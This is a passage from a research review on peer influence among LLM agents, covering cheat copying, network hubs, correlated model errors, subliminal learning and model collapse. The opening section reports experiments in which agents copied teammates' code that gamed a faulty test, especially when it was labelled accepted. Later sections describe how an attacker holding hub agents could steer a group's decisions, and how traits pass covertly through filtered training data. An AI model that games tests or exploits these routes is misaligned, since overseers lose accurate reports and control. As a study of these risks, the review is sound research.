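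Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they came early. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a team with one cheater whose code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after two. In the networks, cheating after three rounds was 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without them. But once the cheat had an "accepted" label, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when it had no label. A note in the record, above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

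Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and never copied it, reporting the faulty test each time. A model that cheated up to about 4 per cent of the time could plausibly produce the same result. The models may also rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### A cascade, a norm or a borrowed method

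The spread of cheating was not a cascade, though it resembled one, because no agent had a private signal about whether cheating was allowed. All the agents had the same instructions and could run the same tests.

Vaid favours the explanation that acceptance creates a norm by showing agents what the system permits. The effect of the labels supports this, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. But agents can get this permission without seeing what other agents did. When agents working alone were told only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team members who were not told this and saw an empty record, only 4 of 68 did.

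A teammate's cheat also gives an agent a method that passed when every honest program had failed. This would explain why so many agents copied cheats that they knew the system had rejected. It also fits the finding that 72 of 84 agents copied the same accepted cheat when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. All 84 copied it when it appeared to be a teammate's, so attributing it to a teammate increased copying fairly little.

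Access to a working method doesn't fully explain the cheating, however. When agents working alone saw a working cheat as a snippet with no author, only 12 of 60 cheated, up from 4 of 60 without it. Warnings prevented a good deal of cheating, even though they offered no better way to pass the test. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later in the same conversation (70 per cent, against 32 per cent of those whose first record was empty), on a new problem where the old code was of no direct use.

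Agents probably copy the cheat both because its acceptance makes it seem permitted and because the code shows them how to do it. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading. If it does, agents probably learn the method from rejected cheats, since a cheat labeled as rejected doesn't seem permitted.

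## Whether hubs and committed agents steer networks of AI agents

In Vaid's networks, the planted cheater was no better connected than any other agent. Testing whether position matters requires a network in which some agents have many more connections than others.

Two papers from October 2026 seem to disagree. Passaro and colleagues found that a committed minority needs far fewer members to overturn a convention if they occupy the hubs. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reported that the shape of the network explained almost nothing about what a population of LLM agents ended up believing.

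### Overturning a convention from the hubs

Passaro and colleagues simulated the naming game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using response tables that Flint and colleagues had made for four LLMs. They tested committed minorities in populations of 10,000 and defined the critical fraction as the smallest committed share that overturned the established word in at least half of 200 runs.

In the most uneven network, agents had between four and 100 connections, with an average of 8.6. In a more even one, 84 per cent of agents had four or five. Each meeting pairs the two agents at the ends of a randomly chosen connection, so an agent with 50 connections plays ten times as often as one with five. The table gives the median critical fraction for each placement and the share of all places in meetings that a minority of that size and placement fills, which follows from how the connections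 are distributed.

| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network: critical fraction | Share of places in meetings | More even network: critical fraction | Share of places in meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

In the uneven network, the number of committed agents needed varies thirteenfold with their position, but their share of the meetings hardly varies. Hubs seem to have more influence than other agents mainly because they take part in more conversations. The shares match only approximately, because each figure is a median over 88 combinations of model, word pair and direction of change. Some combinations lie far from the median, and the mean for hubs is 9 per cent.

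The advantage of using hubs therefore depends on whether an attacker has to acquire whole agents or individual connections. An attacker who can take over existing agents needs only a sixth as many if they choose hubs instead of random agents, but one who has to win each connection separately may gain little by concentrating them in a few accounts.

Hubs had a much smaller advantage when no agent was committed. In the median case, the least-connected agents needed only about 1.5 times as many rounds as the hubs to reach a given rate of successful meetings. By then the hubs had taken part in about eight times as many meetings. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all connections before every meeting, the hubs' lead at a success rate of 80 per cent barely changed, so the lead came from the number of meetings rather than from having particular neighbours.

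### Exceptions among the models

Committed agents were at least as effective on hubs as in random positions, and at least as effective in random positions as at the edge of the network. How much placement mattered depended on the model and the word. For six word pairs, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to make Llama 3.1 populations abandon the less favoured word, and these numbers were too small to reveal any difference between placements in the simulations. In 27 combinations of model, word and placement, the word changed only when at least 95 per cent of the population was committed. Seven of these, all with committed agents in the least-connected positions, required every agent to be committed.

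The effect of the network also varied. With committed agents in random positions, the share of them needed to overturn Phi-4's favoured word fell from 28.8 per cent when anyone could meet anyone to 12.8 per cent when each agent had four fixed partners. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 23.7 to 30.7 per cent. Conventions were easier to overturn in sparser networks in five of the eight combinations of model and direction, so a test in which anyone can meet anyone will often, but not always, overstate how hard a convention would be to overturn in a sparser network.

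### How small models update their beliefs

Dhayalkar studied beliefs about factual claims instead of arbitrary words. He used eight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, each with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 45 claims, 15 were true, 15 were popular myths and 15 had no settled answer.

Each test showed the model a conversation in which it appeared to have already stated a confidence, such as 50 per cent. Another participant then gave an estimate, and the model gave its confidence again. Dhayalkar calculated the new confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to every two-digit answer, which avoids the randomness of a single reply. He used seven starting confidences, seven peer estimates and four wordings for each claim, plus a control with no peer, for a total of 73,080 exchanges across the eight models.

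The weight that an agent gives its peer is

(new confidence − old confidence) / (peer's confidence − old confidence).

An agent that moves from 50 to 62 after hearing 80 has given its peer a weight of 0.4. In an averaging model, this weight always lies between 0 and 1. A move to 90 would give a weight above 1, and a move to 45 would give a negative weight.

The agent's new confidence fell outside the range between its own earlier figure and its peer's in 22 to 68 per cent of exchanges, depending on the model. When the two had disagreed by at least 30 points, 5 to 24 per cent of updates moved away from the peer. No averaging model with fixed, non-negative weights can reproduce such moves.

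Some of these moves may have had little to do with the peer. Suppose the conversation makes a model claim to be 80 per cent sure that people use only a tenth of their brains, although its own view is nearer 20. A peer says 95, and the model answers 60. The formula gives a weight of −1.33, as if the peer had driven the model away, but the model may simply have been returning to its own view. Dhayalkar's control records how the model changes its answer when someone merely asks it to reconsider. If we count only the out-of-range moves that went against this drift, the figures fall to between 4 and 38 per cent, which is still too many for an averaging model. The percentages for moves away from the peer are not adjusted for drift.

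### Agreement on falsehoods

Dhayalkar then ran 12 live agents for eight rounds on four kinds of network, and used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on 27 networks. In each round of the simulations, every agent heard from one randomly chosen neighbour.

Populations of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion) came to believe false claims. The two smallest models moved towards agreeing with true and false claims about equally, so their populations were assenting without weighing the evidence. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters rejected the false claims, but it tended to lower its confidence in general, and its live groups ended up doubting a true claim too. The population tests used only four of the 45 claims. The two false ones were that people use 10 per cent of their brains and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

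The wording of messages affected the result more than the network did. With everything else unchanged, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average final confidence was 61 per cent when the agents' messages were worded as guesses and 30 per cent when they were worded as certainties.

Dhayalkar measured the network by its average number of connections and by its algebraic connectivity, which is zero if the network is in separate pieces and generally rises as the network becomes harder to split. Together, these two measures uniquely explained none of the variation in the final average belief for any model. Among the live groups, changing the network moved final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

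Committed agents also seemed to have little power to steer the population. Dhayalkar fixed up to 10 per cent of agents at 95 per cent confidence that the claim was true, including when it was false. This moved the population's average confidence by at most 15 points. But the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 100 per cent to zero for Llama 3.1 and from 91 to 17 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

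The loss of agreement may partly reflect how Dhayalkar defined consensus, which was a standard deviation of beliefs below 12 points. If a tenth of the agents are fixed at 95 and all the others agree perfectly at 50, the standard deviation across all agents is 13.5. If the calculation included the committed agents, the other agents in some of these populations may have agreed with one another about as well as before.

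### Why the two results are compatible

Without committed agents, the network's structure rarely changed the outcome in either study. Passaro and colleagues found that for 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o with "she" and "he". "She" won every run in large populations where any two agents could meet, while "he" won every run among 100,000 agents with four partners each. Sparse networks mostly slowed agreement, by up to a factor of twelve.

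Algebraic connectivity is also the wrong measure for testing whether hubs have influence. In averaging theory, it determines how fast agents agree, while their influence weights determine what they agree on. If those weights are equal, the consensus is the plain average of the starting opinions, however tightly connected the network is. With equal weights, averaging theory would therefore predict the finding that connectivity explains none of the final belief, although the theory fails Dhayalkar's other tests.

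A network can have influential hubs that his comparison doesn't detect. If an agent's position doesn't affect its starting belief, the hubs in a population of 10,000 start with about the same average belief as everyone else, so their extra influence changes little. The live groups included stars, where a single central agent should matter more. But some central agents will have started above the average and others below it, and their effects can cancel out when the results are averaged, as they did in Becker's experiment on people.

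Dhayalkar reports how many committed agents there were and what they believed, but omits a crucial detail, their positions in the network. If they were placed at random, a tenth of the population would have fallen short of the 16 per cent that Passaro and colleagues typically needed even for an arbitrary word. The result does not rule out a stronger effect from hubs.

Populations of the two smallest Qwen models ended at average confidences of around 90 per cent or more with neutral wording, so committed agents fixed at 95 per cent had little room to push them higher. The models that rejected the false claims provide a fairer test of the committed agents' influence.

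Thirty rounds is far fewer than the 100,000 that Passaro and colleagues allowed. This limit could hide the committed agents' influence if the others gave their peers very little weight, but not if they averaged as readily as in the classical model that Dhayalkar used for comparison. If agents gave each peer half of the weight, a committed 10% who stayed at 95 would raise the others from 50 to about 85 in 30 rounds. If agents gave each peer only a tenth of the weight, the others would reach 62.

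A more likely reason is that the models already had a default level of confidence in the claims. Suppose that agents left to themselves would settle at 20 per cent confidence, and that they move a fifth of the way back towards it each round. In a tenth of rounds, they also meet a committed agent and move halfway towards 95 per cent. The two pulls balance when average confidence is 35 per cent, and the committed agents can't raise it further however long they keep talking. In the naming game, agents have no prior knowledge to pull them back, and each successful meeting with a new word makes them more likely to use it again.

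Model size may contribute as well. Two of the models in the naming game have 32 and 70 billion parameters, while Dhayalkar's largest has 9 billion. But size alone didn't determine which models accepted the falsehoods, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did and the 3-billion-parameter one did not.

Dhayalkar concludes that a designer's choice of network hardly matters. His evidence supports this for small models discussing claims they already know about, with no unusual agent in a prominent position. It doesn't show that a network is equally safe whichever agents an attacker controls.

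### When agents read little except the hub

A hub should matter more if the other agents hear from few sources besides it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* by scoring every source an agent might read. The score combines how much the agent has heard from the source with how central the source is. They raised each score to the power 1/β, where β is the width of attention, and divided by the total to get each source's share.

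Suppose an agent can read a hub with a score of 4 and nine other sources with a score of 1 each. The hub gets 92 per cent of the agent's attention when β is 0.3, 31 per cent when β is 1, and 15 per cent when β is 3. The experiment showed each agent only the smallest set of sources that covered 90 per cent of its attention, so at a β of 0.3 this agent would read only the hub.

In one test, each of 24 agents had a different clue, and the group had to combine the clues to answer correctly. The researchers made the hub an agent that was confident in a wrong answer. The group followed it when attention was narrow, and widening attention raised accuracy by 64 percentage points. When the researchers removed the source of the wrong answer, the group no longer converged on that answer. The hub ran on the same model as the other agents, so they weren't deferring to a more capable agent.

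A rule that lowered a source's priority as more agents read it also helped. Accuracy rose from 10 to 61 per cent over successive rounds of discussion in the clue task, but only from 5 to 18 per cent in a shorter game where agents had to identify a hidden opponent.

This is good evidence that a group can fail when everyone reads one mistaken agent, but weaker evidence that LLM agents would choose to read that agent, because the formula determined which agents they read. An operator faces the same issue when deciding which messages to put in each agent's prompt.

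A well-placed agent can also help. Liu and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in a task that required neighbours to pick different colours. Putting the stronger models at the centre instead of the edge reduced the number of conflicts by 1.5 among eight agents and by 10.6 among 50.

Their results also suggest that averaging theory can work when models don't already know about the question. In a separate test, agents received noisy private signals about an unknown number and were given instructions that tied them to their starting estimates. Predictions from a weighted average accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the groups' final estimates. The agents ran on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one of the models that violated averaging in Dhayalkar's tests. Prior knowledge of the claims may therefore have caused many of those violations, though the tasks and instructions also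 differed in other ways.

Some experiments are designed so that the hub decides for the group. In the star network of *Corrupting Ties* (2026), the hub decides first, four other agents respond, and the hub then makes the final decision. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), six agents report to a hub whose answer becomes the group's. Anyone who corrupts such a hub controls the group's decision without persuading the other agents.

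*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) models persuasion in a star more directly. Each agent's next opinion combines its starting opinion, its current opinion and the opinions it hears. Suppose a hub has ten contacts, everyone starts at 20 per cent confidence, and agents give a tenth of the weight to their starting opinion and split the rest equally between their current opinion and what they hear. If the hub insists on 95 per cent, the ten contacts settle at 81, but if one of the contacts insists on 95 instead, the other nine settle at only 33. In this model, then, position matters for beliefs as well as for conventions, provided that agents average opinions roughly as the equations assume.

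### Hubs that need less persuasion to share

In Passaro and colleagues' naming game, a hub remembers five meetings, like every other agent, and has no information about how many partners it has. To test whether that information changes an agent's behavior, Baumann and Starnini varied how many accounts their post-sharing agents followed.

An agent with more contacts needed a smaller proportion of them to share a post before it became more likely than not to share it too. The ranges cover four posts.

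| Contacts | Proportion that had to share | Number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

An agent that saw two of its ten contacts share a post had at most a 1 per cent chance of sharing it. If 20 of its 100 contacts had shared the post, the chance was between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post.

The threshold rule of Watts and Dodds required the same proportion of each person's contacts to adopt before that person would, which made hubs hard to influence. Among these LLM agents, hubs need a smaller proportion. A hub with 152 contacts has more than seven times as many contacts as an agent with 20, but needs only about twice as many sharers among them. Once 15 per cent of all agents have shared a post, the hub will probably share it too, while the agent with 20 contacts probably will not.

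Hubs also get more chances to share a post, because an agent reconsiders each time another of its contacts shares it. If an agent had a 10 per cent chance of deciding to share each time, one with three contacts would have at most a 27 per cent chance of eventually sharing, while one that saw ten contacts share in turn would have a 65 per cent chance. Once a hub shares the post, many other agents see it.

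At the start, agents with few contacts can still be the easiest to persuade. An agent that followed three accounts, one of which had shared a post about gun rights, shared it 82 per cent of the time. It shared each of the other three posts at most 23 per cent of the time. A sparse network can therefore spread one post quickly and stop another, even when the same model runs every agent.

In simulated networks of 1,000 agents, Baumann and Starnini measured what percentage had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the population. In a network with a few large hubs, this ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent, depending on the post. In a network with a similar average number of contacts but fewer large hubs, it ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent. The initial sharers were random agents in both networks. Starting with hubs should lower these figures, but Baumann and Starnini did not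 test this.

Applying one average response to every agent gave badly wrong predictions, especially in networks with large hubs. This is a reason to be cautious about the results of Passaro and colleagues if real agents can see how many partners they have.

The evidence comes from one model, Mistral 7B, and one prompt, which described the agent as a social media user "that tries to maximize engagement". That instruction could have produced part of the effect, because twenty sharers may look like a better sign of engagement than two, even when both make up a fifth of an agent's contacts. People may behave differently. Baumann and Starnini cite evidence that the proportion of contacts needed to get Skype users to adopt new features did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had, and that highly connected Twitter users were less likely to share any given message.

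### Minorities that can change their minds

Other studies have given some agents in a network a minority opinion but left them free to change it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, ran 100 Gemini 1.5 Flash agents on ten networks. The agents answered yes or no to whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits, and a random 20 per cent started with the minority answer.

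When the minority said "yes", every network reached full agreement within about five rounds. When the minority said "no", the result depended on the network. A lattice, in which agents are linked only to their nearest neighbours, always reached agreement, but a network linking every agent to every other never did. Two networks that depended heavily on a few go-between agents reached agreement in 40 and 50 per cent of runs.

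The model's responses to peer pressure explain much of this. On this question, it usually gave up a "yes" once about 55 per cent of its peers disagreed, but kept a "no" until about 95 per cent did. In a fully connected group with 80 "yes" and 20 "no" agents, the "yes" agents see about 20 per cent disagreement and the "no" agents about 80 per cent, so both keep their answers. If the 80 say "no" instead, the "yes" agents see more than enough disagreement to switch. In a lattice, agents see only their neighbours, among whom disagreement can be much higher than in the whole population.

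Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. Most strongly disagreed at first that it was, while either 10 or 30 per cent strongly agreed. Opinions barely changed in populations using Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) when agents saw only each other's arguments. When agents also saw the distribution of their neighbours' opinions, a 10 per cent minority grew substantially, but only if every link joined agents from opposite camps. With Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), the same information led most agents to agree that the ship was the same in every network except the one with no links between the camps.

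A minority can therefore win without being committed or occupying the hubs. But populations of Llama agents also moved towards agreement when the two sides started equal in number, so the minority may have won because the model already favoured the minority's position.

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026), the effect of committed agents grew steadily as their share rose from 5 to 40 per cent, with no tipping point. All 20 agents heard one another. The models wrote and interpreted the messages, but a separate mathematical rule updated each agent's belief. Akbar and colleagues prove that this rule cannot produce a tipping point, so their result does not show whether LLM agents that update their own beliefs would have one.

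### The comparison still missing

None of these studies compares equal numbers of committed agents placed on hubs, at random and at the edge in a network where LLM agents judge a claim with a known answer and choose which agents to listen to. Passaro and colleagues varied where the committed agents sat but used arbitrary words. Liu and colleagues used questions with right answers but controlled what each agent read. Neither team tested the most capable models of late 2026.

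A small change to Dhayalkar's simulations would fill part of the gap. In one of his three families of networks, new agents link preferentially to those that already have many connections. The best-connected tenth of agents in such a network hold about 32 per cent of the connections, counting each connection once for each agent it joins. If these were the committed agents, the others would meet a committed agent about three times as often as under random placement. In the earlier example, where the model's own view held the population's average confidence in a false claim at 35 per cent, that average would rise to about 53 per cent.

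## Copying through training data and shared sources

Hubs and committed agents influence another agent only if it reads their messages, but models can share mistakes without exchanging any.

### Why a trained copy is not in a cascade

Suppose a developer trains a new reviewer on thousands of verdicts from an older model. The older model tends to approve studies of successful investment funds that leave out the funds that closed, and the new reviewer learns to approve them too. An agent in a cascade may also approve a bad report, but it may have unfavourable evidence of its own that an organiser can ask for. The new reviewer has no such evidence to override, and it still approves the study when it can't see any other verdicts.

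A cascade concerns one report, and one failed test may end it, but the copied habit affects how the model reads every later report with the same flaw. A failed test of one report doesn't correct the habit, so someone has to retrain the model or add a warning to every prompt.

However, the student (the model being trained) has usually learned something before it trains on the teacher's output. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the teachers' own 79.2. The teacher got some questions wrong that the student could answer when trained on correct answers instead. On these questions, the student trained by the teacher was still right 72 per cent of the time, so its earlier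 training worked a little like a private signal.

Students gained most from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. The cost of copying therefore depends on how similar the models' errors are.

### How many opinions a set of models amounts to

Let r be the correlation between the errors of two systems. It is 0 if one system's error gives no information about the other's, and 1 if their errors always match. If n equally accurate systems each estimate a number and every pair has the same r, the variance of the error in their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one system. The average is therefore worth

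n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 3 systems | 10 systems | 100 systems | Upper limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At r = 0.6, a hundred systems amount to fewer than two opinions, and a million would do no better.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed unanimously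 on a wrong answer.

Some of these items are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a defensible reading that most people didn't choose. But on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Copies of one model provide even less independent information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents on the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent.

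*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two parts of the error in rough estimates of quantities by 15 small models: the scatter of a model's repeated answers around its own average for a question, and the model's typical error on that question. The scatter was independent between copies of a model, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Combining answers from thirty copies therefore cancels the scatter but does not reduce the typical error.

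Asking different models didn't remove the typical error either. The models' average errors correlated at 0.83 across questions, or at about 0.65 when the calculation limited the influence of enormous quantities. At a correlation of 0.65, the 15 models together are worth 1.5 independent opinions.

### Shared mistakes across developers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison of models' errors, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used public results for 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and for 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first set and 60 per cent on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 13 and 33 per cent of the time.

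It matters to count only the cases where both models are wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. Goel and colleagues instead correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent. If the results of a real pair match on 91 per cent, the pair is halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and its similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident the models were.

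Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found this, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures.

An answer key with errors could produce the same trend, since good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Hard questions might also lead models to the same wrong answer. Neither seems to explain most of the similarity. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions. In the test of rough estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items barely changed the shared error.

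Recent models still tend to fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed 17 of the 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3 per cent, which is below the observed figure's margin of error (3.0 to 8.1 per cent). Some of the 17 problems may have had faulty answer keys.

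The gap is possible because correlations between pairs don't determine how often everyone fails. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions. In one case, all three miss the first question, and each misses a different one of the others. In another case, nobody misses the first question, and a different pair misses each of the others. In both cases, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one, so the errors of each pair are uncorrelated. Yet all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. The formula for n opinions gives the same result for both cases, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a unanimous mistake.

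Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to grade another. A grader that makes the same error as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71 per cent and a larger Llama model at 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

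Shared errors may also harm the people whom the models assess. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that someone who applies to several firms may in effect get one try if all the firms' models make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been unrelated. The difference overstates the harm from shared error, because firms that ranked everyone correctly would also reject the same weak applicants.

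### Similar answers to open questions

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, collected 50 responses to each request from each model, and measured how close the responses were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

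Random pairs of responses had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs answered different requests, so they had little reason to be alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared responses that expressed different ideas but answered the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

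In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors about time fell into two clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues only partly confirmed this when they collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent and the weaver in only 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were dozens of rarer images. The models strongly favoured the river, but because they already produced alternatives, changing the prompt was enough to make their responses more varied.

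Neither paper compared the models with people answering the same requests. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett made that comparison for creative tasks and found that LLMs' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

### Whether a few models act as hubs

A model can be a hub without sending any messages if many other models descend from it. Suppose that in a panel of 20 models, 12 are near copies of one base model and the other eight are independent. The base model's errors then have an influence weight of 60 per cent, and the panel is worth 2.6 independent opinions. If the 12 near copies shared a single vote, the panel would be worth nine.

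Models known to be related do share more errors. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Two related Llama models, one of which could also read images, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time.

But these ties explain only a small part of the similarity. Pairs of models with neither tie still agreed about 40 per cent of the time when both were wrong, against 13 per cent by chance. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three most similar pairs were all models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

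Unrecorded copying could account for some of the rest. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and knew of no public link between them. Agreement that close is hard to explain by similar training documents alone. For most pairs, however, the evidence doesn't show whether one model copied the other or both drew on a common source. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or contamination by AI-written text may have caused the similarity they found, but developers don't publish enough about their training for anyone to test either explanation.

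A correlation between models' errors also doesn't show the direction of copying. If models A and B share a mistake, B may have been trained on A's output, A on B's, or both on the same web page. To show that a few models act as hubs, researchers would need to trace particular errors from one model to later models from other companies. A developer could plant a harmless peculiarity in one model's output and look for it in those later models.

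### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Such a trace may not be visible in the text. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, a student model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which an experimenter instructs a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and has it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

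Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same parameter values, which are usually set at random before training. When the starting values match, adjusting the student to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to move all of the student's parameters towards the teacher's, including those behind the preference. Consistent with this, they found no transfer between models with different starting values.

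In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that a common origin isn't strictly necessary. They trained small "student" models on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from teachers without the preference. The table shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students. Pythia and OLMo are two families of open models.

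| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting values, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting values, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models occurs but is usually slight. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the effect relies on components specific to each model.

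In the Pythia models, much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn in the same proportions, the students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. In OLMo models, they acquired only 5 to 36 per cent. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a model's parameters, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters.

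Descendants of one popular open model all inherit its parameters. Training one descendant on another's output therefore resembles the cases in the table's upper rows, and an unwanted trait may pass between them even if the developer deletes every mention of it. Between companies with separately trained models, traits pass weakly through numbers but may pass more strongly through ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences crossed between model families through text that researchers had filtered to remove those preferences.

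These experiments are about favourite animals, and Tang's mostly used models with 160 million parameters. They show that a filter can miss what a student model learns, but they don't measure how many factual mistakes spread this way.

### Repeated training on generated text

If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, errors could build up from one generation to the next. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rarer parts of what they had learned and eventually degrade, an effect they called model collapse. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse happens when each generation's data replaces the original data, and that adding generated data to the original prevents it.

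Ideas can disappear when models learn only from other models' writing. Suppose a model learns from 100 documents and writes 100 new ones at random, reproducing ideas in the proportions it saw. If the next model learns only from the new documents, an idea that appeared in just one original has a 37 per cent chance of being lost. If this process repeats, the chance that two randomly chosen documents express different ideas falls by an average of 1 per cent per generation. This measure of variety halves after 69 generations and eventually reaches zero.

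Now suppose every generation adds its 100 documents to the pool and nobody deletes any. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so chance has less and less effect. The total expected loss of variety stays below 1 per cent, even over endless generations, and no idea can vanish.

Keeping the originals preserves variety but adds no evidence. After nine generations the pool has 1,000 documents, but they contain no more information about the world than the first 100 did. A model that treated them as 1,000 independent reports would make the same error as the naive agents in a queue.

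As of 2026, collapse is a risk of particular ways of handling data, not an inevitable result of training on generated text. The calculation leaves out the effect of model output on people. If people change their minds after reading it, even the new documents they write are partly copies of it.

### An AI aggregator in an averaging model

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this loop by adding an AI system to DeGroot's averaging model. The system, which they call an aggregator, learns from everyone's current beliefs and reports one figure back to everyone. Let m(t) be the weighted average of beliefs on which it trains in round t. Its output is then

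a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t),

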